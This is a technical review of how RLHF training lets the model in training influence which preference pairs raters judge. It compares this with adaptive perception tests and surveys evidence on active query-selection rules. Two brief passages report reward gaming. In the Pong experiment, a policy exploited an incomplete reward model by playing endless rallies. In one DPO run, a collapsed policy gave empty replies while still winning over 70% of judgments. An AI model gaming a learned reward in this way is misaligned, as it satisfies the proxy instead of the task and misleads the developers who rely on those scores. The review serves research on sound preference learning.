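# Biases introduced when the system being trained chooses which preference questions humans answer

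## What does it mean for a system to choose the questions people answer?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good result but most people can tell a better one from a worse one, such as summarising an article or answering a question politely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use it after a long first stage of training on text. They show people called raters two outputs at a time, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more outputs like the ones they picked. Each such question put to one rater is called a query.

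In RLHF, the two outputs a rater compares usually come from the model being trained, so the model's current state affects what people are asked, and their answers affect its next state. A pollster, by contrast, writes the whole questionnaire before the first interview. Researchers in psychophysics, the measurement of perception, have for decades used tests that choose each question based on earlier answers, which is called adaptive querying. They know a fair amount about how such tests go wrong, but how much of that knowledge applies to AI depends on the details of the training.

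### The training cycle

The standard description comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, in these steps:

1. People write good replies to a set of prompts (a prompt is the text a user types in), and the developer trains the model to imitate them. This gives a starting policy. "Policy" is the term for the system in training, seen as a rule that produces outputs with certain probabilities.
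2. The policy produces several outputs for the same prompt and raters compare them. About 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, ranking between four and nine outputs at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise choices.
3. The developer fits a reward model to the choices. This is a second network, which takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, the output's score.
4. The developer trains the policy to produce outputs with high scores, minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point.

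Written out, the last step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where r is the score of output y to prompt x, π is the policy and π_ref the starting policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and β sets how heavily drift counts. The penalty has a direct bearing on queries. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, it stops the policy from wandering away from the outputs on which the reward model is accurate. Those are, roughly, the kinds of output that people have already compared.

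The developer can then return to step 2 with the improved policy. Ouyang and colleagues allowed for this, though most of their comparisons still came from policies at the imitation stage. A single pass is now rare in production, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Theorists call RLHF offline when the set of answers stays fixed and online when new answers arrive during training, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.

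Fitting a reward model takes an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the model predicts that raters prefer A 73% of the time. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and no gap gives 50%. Fitting works backward from the choices to the gap, so if raters chose A in 73 of 100 comparisons with B, the best-fitting gap is about 1. Scores of 12 and 11 would predict the same choices as 2 and 1, so the data can't determine where zero lies, and the developer has to set it by convention.

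Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known fact about the penalised objective above: the policy that maximises it gives each output its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

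and the extra term cancels when both outputs answer the same prompt. So the developer can put the log ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula where the score used to stand and fit the policy to people's choices directly. There is still a learned objective in DPO. It is implicit in the policy's probabilities, and it depends on which pairs people compared just as an explicit reward model does.

### Three ways for a system to affect its queries

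A system "chooses" the questions people answer if a different policy would have led to them seeing different pairs, whether or not anything like an intention is involved. Any such arrangement counts as policy-dependent query sampling. This overlaps with adaptive querying, but either can occur without the other. An eye test adapts to the patient's answers but involves no policy. If a single batch of pairs is drawn from a starting policy, the pairs depend on that policy without adapting to anything.

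The most common and least conspicuous way a policy influences the questions is by writing the outputs that people compare. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chatbot, describes raters writing a prompt and then choosing between replies from two variants of the model. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons in weekly batches, and it gathered new pairs from the latest version before each round of tuning. No rule selected interesting pairs, but the questions still got harder as the model improved, and raters marked a growing share of pairs as "negligibly better" or "unsure". Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched raters' choices on 80.7% of helpfulness pairs with a clear winner but only 54.7% of the near-ties, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

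Developers want this dependence. Meta wanted it because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on kinds of output it wasn't trained on, so a fixed set of questions becomes less useful as the policy changes. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, reports that the field works on the assumption that the best preference data come from the model in training or its close relatives. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic used repeated online training partly because an earlier dataset had few comparisons among high-quality replies. Meta later relied less on any single policy. For the image-related preference data in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it drew replies from a pool of its best recent models and updated the pool every week.

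The system can influence the prompts as well as the outputs that people compare. Most of InstructGPT's prompts were texts that customers had typed into earlier versions of the same model. Lambert notes that when raters judge every turn of a conversation, the conversation normally continues from the reply they chose, so each answer determines the context for the next question.

A selection rule influences the questions more deliberately. The system has more candidate pairs than people can judge, and a formula based on its own uncertainty picks among them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fitted several reward models at once and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) computes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the chance that one reply beats another and uses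 the two bounds to decide which replies to compare. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the general method, which is to score every available pair by how informative its answer would be and ask about the pair with the highest score. The policy still affects which questions people answer, since it usually supplies the candidates, but now the reward model's mistakes affect them too. A rule that selects for uncertainty is unlikely to choose pairs on which the current model is confidently wrong.

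Finally, the system may compose the question itself. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced ReQueST, an algorithm that generates hypothetical behaviour for a person to judge. Because the queries aren't limited to what the current policy does, the system can learn that a state is unsafe without entering it. However, it needs a model good enough to generate plausible behaviour. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a language model interviews a user with free-form questions. In *BED-LLM* (2025), Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues have the model repeatedly pick the question with the greatest expected information gain, given the answers so far. Both methods aim to learn what one user wants, rather than to train a general model on the choices of many raters.

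It is hard for outsiders to tell how much companies rely on each arrangement. Lambert calls the collection of preference data "one of the most opaque pieces of the pipeline" and, as of 2026, knows of no open model released with all its human preference data and the methods behind it. The balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is also unknown. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosures and found that the average had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, with training data among the most opaque topics. Meta, whose reports supply much of the detail above, published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The best public evidence on how a large company picks its pairs therefore describes models from 2023 and 2024.

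### The comparison with perception experiments

An experimenter in psychophysics varies a physical quantity, such as the brightness of a spot of light, and records how often an observer detects the stimulus. The curve relating the two is called the psychometric function and is usually S-shaped. Treutwein (1995), in *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures*, illustrates it with a task in which the observer had to say which of nine patches on a display contained a brief interruption. When the interruption was too short to notice, the observer was right 9.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When it was very long, the observer still missed 2.4% of trials. The threshold is the stimulus level at which performance reaches a preset rate, which was 55.5% correct in this task.

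Researchers often fit a logistic curve to such data. In *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a study of eyesight, the formula is, with the letters changed,

$$P(x) = g + \frac{1-g-l}{1+e^{-s(x-m)}}$$

where x is the strength of the stimulus, m the threshold (the position of the curve) and s the slope (its steepness). The guess rate g and the lapse rate l allow for "seen" answers when there is nothing to see and "not seen" answers when the stimulus is obvious. Now let x be the score of output A and m the score of output B, set the slope to 1, and drop guesses and lapses. What remains is the Bradley-Terry model. Christiano and colleagues even kept a version of the lapses: they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that their curve levels off at 5% and 95%.

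| Perception experiment | Feedback training |
|---|---|
| Stimulus | Pair of outputs |
| Observer | Rater |
| Threshold | Score at which an output ties with its rival |
| Slope | Scale of reward differences |
| Staircase, which weakens or strengthens the stimulus after each answer | Selection rule for pairs |

Liu and colleagues describe models that help explain the row on slope. In these models, each rater has a reliability factor that multiplies the score gap. A gap of 1 judged by a rater with a factor of 2 therefore predicts the same choices as a gap of 2 judged by a rater with a factor of 1. If a developer fits a model without that factor, consistent answers lead to large estimated gaps. Large gaps count for more relative to the drift penalty, so training moves the policy further from its starting point.

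The match is loose in other respects. Treutwein limits the review to stimuli that vary along one dimension, and notes that with two dimensions the threshold is a closed curve rather than a number. A reward model built on a language model scores a representation with thousands of dimensions (4,096 for LLaMA 7B). A perhaps worse mismatch is that the experimenter sets the strength of the stimulus and so knows it, while the developer can only estimate the gap between two scores from the answers to earlier queries.

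The perception experiment also tests one observer at a time, whereas a reward model usually pools many people's judgments. InstructGPT's raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model with a single set of scores treats all the disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. The disagreement could equally reflect different tastes, in which case there is no single curve to find, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The stimuli in a perception experiment also stay fixed, as an optician's chart does while the patient reads it. Liu and colleagues point out that classical ranking models likewise compare a fixed collection of items with constant scores, whereas in RLHF the policy keeps generating new outputs.

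### What "distort" can mean

People who worry that adaptive questions distort the result may mean any of three problems, and measures that help with one do not help with another.

One kind of bias is finite-sample bias, an average error that shrinks as data accumulate. Treutwein defines measurement bias as the difference between the true threshold and the average of many estimates of it. Nobody knows a real observer's true threshold, so only simulations can reveal the bias. A biased estimate can still be consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the data grow without limit. Waiting for more answers or paying more raters therefore fixes the problem.

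Neither helps when the estimate is heading for the wrong value. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated tests of depth perception with 60 to 120 trials. When the simulated observer's curve rose steadily, as the methods assumed, the adaptive methods had median biases below 1%. Some real observers, however, lose the sense of depth again when the images in the two eyes differ too much, so their curve rises and then falls. For simulated observers like these, the same methods were off by more than 4,000%, and extra trials made little difference. The cause was a misspecified model, one that could not match the observer's answers at any setting. Adaptive questioning alone did not cause the error, because a method that fixes its stimuli in advance also failed. Once the researchers allowed the curve to fall, every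 method's median bias dropped below 5%. In reward learning, a misspecified model can make training converge on the wrong objective. The choice of queries matters because a misspecified model fits best where the queries are densest, and those may not be the cases where the objective most needs to be right (the target distribution).

Finally, the questions may change the answers. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* argues from rats' choices that the influence of earlier trials can look like inattention on a psychometric curve. A rater who has just read twenty polished replies might similarly judge the next one more harshly, though this is an analogy, not a finding about raters. If this happens, a reward model could fit every recorded answer and still be misleading, because the same people would have answered differently if the questions had come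 in another order.

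## How do adaptive methods choose questions when measuring people, and what do they save?

The method of constant stimuli, which the physicist Gustav Fechner described in 1860, is the classical, non-adaptive way to measure a threshold. The experimenter picks a handful of stimulus levels beforehand, presents each many times in random order, and fits a psychometric function to the answers. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, gives the rule of thumb that the levels should range from one that people detect about 10% of the time to one they detect about 90% of the time. Experimenters often have to run a preliminary experiment to find roughly where those levels lie.

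Experimenters who fix the stimulus levels in advance waste trials because they don't yet know the threshold. Watson and Fitzhugh (1990), in *The method of constant stimuli is inefficient*, simulated an experimenter whose first guess at the threshold had a standard deviation of 6 decibels (a logarithmic unit of strength) around the true value. The experimenter used five equally spaced levels centred on the guess. The simulated observer went from 51% correct, which is almost pure guessing, to 99% correct over about 14 decibels. When the levels were only 1 decibel apart, the whole set often missed the threshold. A spacing of 4 decibels worked best, but the levels then covered 16 decibels, so at least one level, and usually more, fell where the observer was either guessing or nearly always right.

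### Staircases

In a simple up-down staircase, the experimenter makes the next stimulus weaker by a fixed step if the observer sees the current one, and stronger by the same step if not. Starting from a brightness of 10 with a step of 2, an observer might see 10, see 8, miss 6, see 8 and miss 6. Each change of direction is called a reversal. Levitt recommends continuing for at least six or eight reversals and averaging the levels at the peaks and valleys. That average estimates the level at which the observer answers "yes" half the time, because the next step is more likely to be down when the stimulus is above this level and up when it is below. The idea came partly from outside perception research. Treutwein notes that the statisticians Dixon and Mood worked out an analysis of such data in the 1940s to find how far a weight must fall to set off an explosive.

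A staircase requires few assumptions about the observer. The chance of a "yes" must rise with the strength of the stimulus, at least over the range tested, but the experimenter doesn't need a formula for how it rises. The levels will also follow a threshold that drifts during the session. Step size is hard to choose because large steps place many trials far from the threshold, while small steps take many trials to reach it. For a version whose steps shrink as the test goes on, Levitt reports that a first step of twice the best size loses 25% of the efficiency, while a first step of half the best size loses nearly all of it. An observer who notices the rule can also anticipate the next stimulus, so experimenters randomly mix trials from two staircases.

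In many perception tasks the observer has to say which of two intervals contained the stimulus, and guessing is right half the time. A staircase that aims for 50% is no use there. Levitt's transformed staircases solve this by lowering the stimulus only after several correct answers in a row and raising it after any error. If the rule demands two correct answers, the levels settle where the chance of getting two in a row is one half. With p for the chance of a correct answer,

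$$p^2 = 0.5, \qquad p \approx 0.707$$

A rule that requires three answers before a step settles at 79.4%, and one that requires four settles at 84.1%. Reversing the rules gives 29.3% for two answers and 15.9% for four. The experimenter therefore chooses which point on the curve to study by setting how many answers trigger a step.

### QUEST and the Psi method

The next level in a staircase depends on the last answer or the last few. QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, uses all the answers so far. King-Smith, Grigsby and colleagues (1994), in *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method*, explain it step by step:

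1. The experimenter assigns a probability to each possible threshold before the test. King-Smith and colleagues based theirs on 18,944 thresholds measured earlier in their laboratory.
2. The first stimulus goes at the most probable threshold.
3. After the answer, a computer multiplies the probability of each candidate threshold by the chance that an observer with that threshold would have given this answer. This is Bayes' theorem, apart from rescaling the results to sum to one.
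4. The next stimulus goes at the peak of the new distribution, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the threshold could be 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the curve is logistic with a slope of 1. The first stimulus is at 2. An observer would see it 73% of the time if their threshold were 1, 50% if it were 2 and 27% if it were 3. If the observer sees it, the new probabilities are 37%, 50% and 13%.

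The peak is still at 2, so QUEST would present the same stimulus again, although the answer has made a low threshold more likely. The mean of the distribution has moved to about 1.8. King-Smith and colleagues compared placing stimuli at the mean, median and peak by working through every possible sequence of answers in tests of up to 20 trials, which avoids the random error of simulation. Of the three, the mean gave the most precise estimates and the peak the least precise. They call the version that uses the mean ZEST. A rule that picks the stimulus expected to leave the smallest variance after the next trial did slightly better than ZEST.

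The Psi method of Kontsevich and Tyler (1999) also looks one trial ahead, but it tracks the threshold and the slope together and measures uncertainty by entropy. For a set of candidate values θ, here combinations of threshold and slope, entropy is

$$H(\theta) = -\sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\log_2 P(\theta)$$

It is zero when one candidate is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. Before each trial, the computer goes through the available stimuli. For each one it works out how probable a "yes" and a "no" are, what the distribution over θ would become after either answer, and how much entropy would remain on average. It then picks the stimulus that leaves the least. This is the same as picking the one with the greatest expected information gain (EIG), the average drop in entropy that an answer r to stimulus x will bring:

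$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(\theta) - \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, H(\theta \mid r, x)$$

In the example with three candidate thresholds, the entropy starts at 1.5 bits. Presenting a stimulus of 2 reduces it to 1.42 bits whichever answer the observer gives, a gain of 0.08 bits. The expected gain from a stimulus of 5 is less than 0.02 bits, because the observer would probably see it under any of the three thresholds. BED-LLM applies the same criterion to questions in words.

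The formula works for any θ from which one can calculate the chance of each answer. In *Bayesian adaptive estimation of threshold versus contrast external noise functions*, Lesmes, Jeon and colleagues adapted the approach to curves that describe how thresholds change when the experimenter adds visual noise. Measuring these curves had often taken more than 2,000 trials. Watson's *QUEST+* extends QUEST to many more designs, including one that places items on a scale from people's choices between pairs, which is close to what a reward model does.

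When a test has more than one unknown, though, someone has to decide how much the uncertainty about each one matters. The plain Psi method gives entropy about the slope and the threshold equal weight. The Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method* describes a later variant, psi-marginal, in which the experimenter labels each parameter as of primary interest, a nuisance or fixed. The method then reduces uncertainty about nuisance parameters only to the extent that this helps estimate the parameters of interest.

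### Where the saving comes from

A short calculation shows why it matters where the trials go. The chance p of a "yes" follows the logistic curve given earlier, with threshold m, slope b and no guesses or lapses:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(x-m)}}$$

Fisher information measures how much an answer reveals about an unknown quantity. For a yes-or-no answer it equals the squared rate at which p changes with that quantity, divided by the variance of the answer, which is p(1−p). When the threshold moves, p changes at the rate −bp(1−p), which gives

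$$I_m = \frac{b^2p^2(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)} = b^2\,p(1-p)$$

The information from one trial is greatest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25b². At p = 0.95 it is 0.0475b², so one trial at the threshold gives as much information as about 5.3 trials with a stimulus that the observer sees 95% of the time. At 99% the ratio is about 25. Information from independent trials adds up, and with many trials the variance of a good estimate is about one divided by the total information. With a slope of 1, 100 trials at the threshold give a standard error of 0.2, and matching that at the 95% level takes about 526 trials. Treutwein uses the same quantity as a benchmark for an ideal procedure. For a logistic curve at its midpoint, the ideal variance after n trials is 4/(nb²).

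The result for the slope is very different. When the slope changes, p changes at the rate (x−m)p(1−p), and the same division gives

$$I_b = (x-m)^2\,p(1-p)$$

Answers at the threshold give no information about steepness, however many are collected, because every logistic curve with the same threshold passes through 50% there. The information peaks about 2.4/b away from the threshold on either side, where p is near 0.08 and 0.92. Trials are needed on both sides because a steeper curve and a lower threshold can predict the same answers at a single level.

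Trials placed to estimate the slope still provide about 31% of the possible information about the threshold, but trials placed at the threshold provide none about the slope. For a slightly different curve, the cumulative normal, Levitt found that testing at levels where the observer says "yes" about 16% and 84% of the time gives roughly 70% of the best attainable precision for both.

Simulations show that estimating the slope takes many more trials than estimating the threshold. According to *Efficient Adaptive Sampling of the Psychometric Function by Maximizing Information Gain*, a method that minimises expected entropy takes about 30 trials to estimate a threshold to within 2 decibels and about 500 to estimate the slope comparably well. In *Estimation of psychometric functions from adaptive tracking procedures*, Leek, Hanna and Marshall (1992) estimated slopes from ordinary transformed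 staircases, running 1,000 simulated tests for each combination of settings, with lengths from 50 to 600 trials. The slopes were mostly accurate at 200 trials or more, but shorter tests made the curve look too steep on average. Some short tests produced an infinitely steep curve because the observer happened to perform at chance at one level and perfectly at the next. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* notes that experimenters often fix the slope in advance to avoid the extra trials, though this can bias the threshold if the chosen slope is wrong.

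The same arithmetic applies to the Bradley-Terry model, and so to pairs of outputs. One comparison on which raters would split evenly gives as much information about the gap between two scores as 5.3 comparisons on which 95% would agree. But comparisons that would split raters exactly evenly give no information about how consistent raters are, which corresponds to the slope. Both results are derived from the formula, not from data on raters.

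Guessing makes answers less informative. For a task in which the observer picks one of two intervals, King-Smith and colleagues calculated that the best single level to test is the one at which the observer is right about 90% of the time. *Statistical properties of forced-choice psychometric functions* (McKee, Klein and Teller, 1985) found that, even at well-chosen levels, threshold estimates from such tasks were about twice as variable as those from yes-or-no questions. Treutwein recommends about 50 trials for these tasks and 20 for yes-or-no questions. A preference query also offers two options, but neither is correct, and the probability of choosing a given option can range from 0 to 100%. In this respect it resembles the yes-or-no task, which needs fewer trials.

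### How large is the saving?

Watson and Fitzhugh define relative efficiency as the ratio of the number of trials two methods need to reach the same standard deviation. They ran constant stimuli 500 times with 100 trials each and the adaptive methods 1,000 times with 64 trials each. QUEST was 2.5 to 5 times as efficient as the best version of constant stimuli, depending on the number of trials. For example, a result that took 60 trials with constant stimuli took about 17 with QUEST. The average error was modest for every method, so QUEST's advantage was in precision.

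The transformed staircase, another adaptive method, needed about twice as many trials as QUEST when the researchers fitted a curve to all its answers. When they averaged only its last four reversals, which was also common practice, it was about as imprecise as constant stimuli. The trials were in the same places both times and only the analysis differed, so a poor analysis can lose the benefit of good placement.

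The main dissent came from *The step method* (Simpson, 1989), which compared constant stimuli with two adaptive methods, one of them nearly identical to QUEST. In simulations of up to 100 trials, the methods differed little in efficiency. Simpson and one other person then judged which of two fields held more dots, and each method measured each threshold in four blocks of 40 trials. Neither the thresholds nor their variability differed significantly between methods. Constant stimuli gave the most variable thresholds for one observer and the least variable for the other.

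Watson and Fitzhugh's objection to an earlier paper by Simpson also applies to the simulations, which used the same set-up. Simpson drew the upper end of the test range from values above the true threshold and the lower end from values below it. The threshold therefore always lay inside the range, and the range could be narrow only if its centre was close to the threshold. A real experimenter can't arrange this without already knowing the threshold. The objection seems right, and it explains the disagreement well, because Simpson's set-up removes the problem that makes constant stimuli wasteful.

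This doesn't refute the experiment with people, but that experiment was small. A standard deviation calculated from four blocks is very uncertain, and Simpson suspected that the range of stimuli had been narrow, as it probably is in most experiments. Simpson also cites three earlier studies that found methods roughly equivalent, but at least two of them only compared adaptive methods with one another, so they provide little evidence about constant stimuli. The dissent does establish that adapting saves less when the experimenter already knows enough to place a few levels close to the threshold.

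The most recent comparison, which used simulated tests of depth perception by Chopin and colleagues, found a larger advantage. After 120 trials, estimates from constant stimuli had 3.6 times as much spread as those from psi-marginal. If spread shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, as it usually does, constant stimuli would need about 13 times as many trials to match that precision. The researchers concede that constant stimuli would have shown less bias if they had let the fitted lapse rate vary, but they ruled this out because it would have given that method an extra parameter. Psi-marginal also did about as well with 60 trials as the plain Psi method did with 120. This would be expected if plain Psi used many of its trials to estimate the slope, which the researchers did not need.

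The simulations also included people who answered at random. When the fitted curve could rise or fall, constant stimuli wrongly assigned these people a measurable threshold in more than half of the tests. Psi-marginal did so in about 4% of tests after 60 trials and 0.15% after 120. Adapting alone doesn't explain the difference, because plain Psi, which is also adaptive, made the same error in more than a fifth of tests. When the curve could only rise, no method made this error in more than about 1% of tests.

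Averaging these results into a single figure would be unwise. Treutwein declined to rank procedures from the published comparisons, partly because many covered only a few methods and some seemed to favour the author's own. The second concern applies here too, since Watson co-invented QUEST, Simpson's paper introduced one of the adaptive methods it tested, and Chopin and colleagues included a new variant of psi-marginal. In tests on people, practice and tiredness also shift a person's threshold, and these shifts are hard to tell apart from the method's errors. Still, the simulations that start with realistic uncertainty about the threshold all show that adaptive methods save trials, and a saving of at least half seems a safe estimate for a good adaptive method that measures a single threshold.

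However, Treutwein and Strasburger point out in *Fitting the psychometric function* that methods like QUEST owe their efficiency to assumptions about the shape of the curve, which researchers have rarely checked. Checking them requires answers to stimuli well above and well below the threshold. The method of constant stimuli collects these answers routinely, which Levitt counts as an advantage, but adaptive methods skip most of those trials.

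## Does choosing questions adaptively save labels when training from human feedback?

A developer can save labels by asking people about the current policy's outputs, and can try to save more by picking the most informative pairs among those outputs. The evidence for the first method is much stronger than the evidence for the second. The largest reported saving came from using both.

### Asking about what the policy does now

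Christiano and colleagues examined both ideas in 2017. Their policies controlled simulated robots and played Atari video games, and people compared clips of one or two seconds. To select pairs by disagreement, they fitted three reward models, each to a different random resample of the answers, and sent people the pairs on which the models differed most. They chose from ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed.

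The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. A program answered the queries according to the true score, 700 times for each robot task and about 5,500 times for each game. Replacing the disagreement rule with random pairs did not consistently worsen the results, and it improved them in some tasks. The researchers called their rule "a crude approximation" and said they would rather have chosen queries by the expected value of the answer.

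Collecting every query at the start of training did much more damage. The policy later reached situations that no query had covered, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part. In Pong, a table-tennis game, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Queries collected during training would have shown people those rallies. This is the main argument for letting the policy affect the questions, although doing so also creates a feedback loop between the policy and the reward model.

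Later work on simulated robots gave the disagreement rule a better result. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with simulated teachers that have human-like flaws, such as giving the wrong answer 10% of the time or calling close pairs equal. On a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, rules that picked uncertain pairs beat random selection over ten runs, but rules that picked pairs to cover the widest range of behaviour did not. The uncertain pairs produced more ties, yet the policy learned more from them. This comparison covers only one task, however, and the researchers found that the effects of such design choices varied between tasks.

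A query can also improve the reward model without helping the policy. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied algorithms that store and reuse old behaviour. In a small test, the policy had to cross a square to reach a goal. A disagreement rule applied to the whole store mostly picked clips of places that the current policy no longer visited. Random picks from the whole store had the same problem. The researchers instead picked at random from only the most recent behaviour, usually the last ten runs.

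With this change and two others, their method beat the disagreement rule on six movement tasks and three manipulation tasks. Tests that added the changes one by one showed that the new queries contributed to the improvement. Taking 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole store instead hurt performance.

Whether a query is wasted depends on what the developer wants the reward model for. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that is learning to grasp blocks while its overseer tells it not to harm people. They count this advice as irrelevant to the robot's current learning. A developer whose target distribution includes encounters with people would want the advice even if the robot learned to grasp more slowly.

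Hu and colleagues also note that the misalignment doesn't arise when all the candidates come from the current policy. Christiano and colleagues drew all of theirs from the current policy, so something else must explain why their disagreement rule failed in some tasks. Some studies of language models do the same, and the remaining question is how to pick among those candidates.

### What the selection rules look for

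Suppose that a language model has written several replies to a prompt, and that two reward models, fitted to the same answers, predict the chance that raters will prefer the first reply in each of three pairs:

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Entropy of the average prediction | Expected information gain | Average score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |
| B | 10% | 90% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0 |
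| C | 95% | 95% | 0.29 bits | 0 bits | 2.9 |

An entropy rule picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to even, so it can't distinguish A from B. Expected information gain about which model is right favours B, because an answer would count against one of the models. Disagreement rules also favour B. They score a pair by the variance of the models' predictions or, as in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), by p(1−p), where p is the fraction of models that predict the first option will be preferred. A margin rule picks C, which has the largest predicted gap.

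*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the difference between a pair of replies that may split raters and a pair that is informative to compare. The prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. By the paper's measure, the least informative pair of replies was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Raters might well split evenly on it, but only because the replies mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

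The rules also embody different views of how large the gap between two replies should be. Perception researchers place trials near the threshold, which corresponds to a near-tie. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, a paper on active reward modelling, argue for moderate differences. They treat the reward model as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that a network computes from the text, and the weights are the unknowns. If the features of two outputs differ by a vector d, and raters prefer the first output with probability p, the comparison adds

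$$p(1-p)\,d\,d^{\top}$$

to the Fisher information about the weights. The factor p(1−p) is largest for a tie, while the factor in d grows as the outputs become less alike. Near-identical replies and hopeless mismatches therefore both provide little information.

The conflict with perception research is smaller than it looks because the two fields estimate different things. With a single feature, the information a comparison gives about the feature's weight follows the earlier formula for the slope of a psychometric function, so a tie provides none and a likely but uncertain winner provides the most. With several features, two outputs can tie overall but differ greatly, as when one is more accurate and the other is clearer. Such a tie shows how raters trade accuracy against clarity, but the developer still needs pairs with a likely winner to learn how large the weights are.

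Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimal design, which picks the batch of pairs that maximizes the determinant of the total information. This roughly means shrinking the uncertainty about all the weights together. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that a developer often only needs to know which reply wins. Knowing that the gap between two scores lies between 1 and 5 is enough to identify the winner, while a much more precise estimate, between −0.2 and 0.3, leaves the winner unknown. They would ask about the pair with the unknown winner, and they report that their methods need fewer labels than earlier ones.

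The guarantee assumes that raters' answers follow the fitted model, and the approach can require many answers. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of answers, so halving the true gap between two options roughly quadruples the number needed to find the winner. But raters care least about the outcome when the gap is small, so a mistake about a very close pair may do little harm.

At the other extreme, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that picks pairs with large margins. The rule comes from a 2024 paper by Muldrew and colleagues, and researchers disagree about what it does. Shen and colleagues also describe it as seeking the largest differences. *CoAct* (2026), which proposes a way of combining human and AI labels, compares its method against the rule but describes it as selecting the pairs with the lowest certainty. Following these two descriptions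 would mean picking pairs from opposite ends of the same list, so results for the "same" rule may not be comparable.

### The case against selection

Oh and colleagues compared active and random selection of reply pairs in an online version of DPO. At each step, the policy wrote several replies per prompt, a judge compared the replies in some pairs, and the researchers updated the policy on the results. Both methods received the same number of labels.

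The active rule first kept the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those on which the policy spread its probability over many replies. From these prompts, it picked the pairs of replies with the largest implicit reward margin, which is the gap between the scores that DPO derives from the policy's own probabilities.

The four policies had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The judges were three reward models of varying quality and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and no people took part. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with 10,000 examples each, and the researchers ran each combination three times. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained policy to its starting version, and tracked scores on seven standard benchmarks to see whether training damaged the policy's general abilities.

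Active selection brought no consistent gain. Random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of the paper's 27 combinations of task, judge and model, and active selection in the other 10, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With GPT-5 judges, random pairs had the higher win rate in all six combinations. On harmlessness, for instance, GPT-5-mini preferred the trained version of Qwen3-1.7B 85% of the time after training on random pairs and 66% after active selection. On general instructions, two of the three GPT-5 judges slightly preferred the starting policy to the one trained with active selection.

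Active selection also took 20.2 times as long as random selection. One cycle of choosing queries and updating the policy took 180.93 seconds, compared with 8.95 seconds for random pairs. The extra computing time could be worth paying for if it reduced the number of expensive human answers needed, but it did not do so in this experiment.

The main exception was Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With a safety-focused reward model as judge, training on random pairs lowered its benchmark accuracy by 9.6 percentage points on average, while active selection left it unchanged. With the weakest judge, accuracy fell by 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 points with active selection. These losses came from a few runs in which the policy collapsed. In one example with the safety-focused judge, the policy ended up giving empty replies to all 16 test prompts while its win rate was above 70%. Oh and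 colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance in fragile settings, even if it doesn't save labels.

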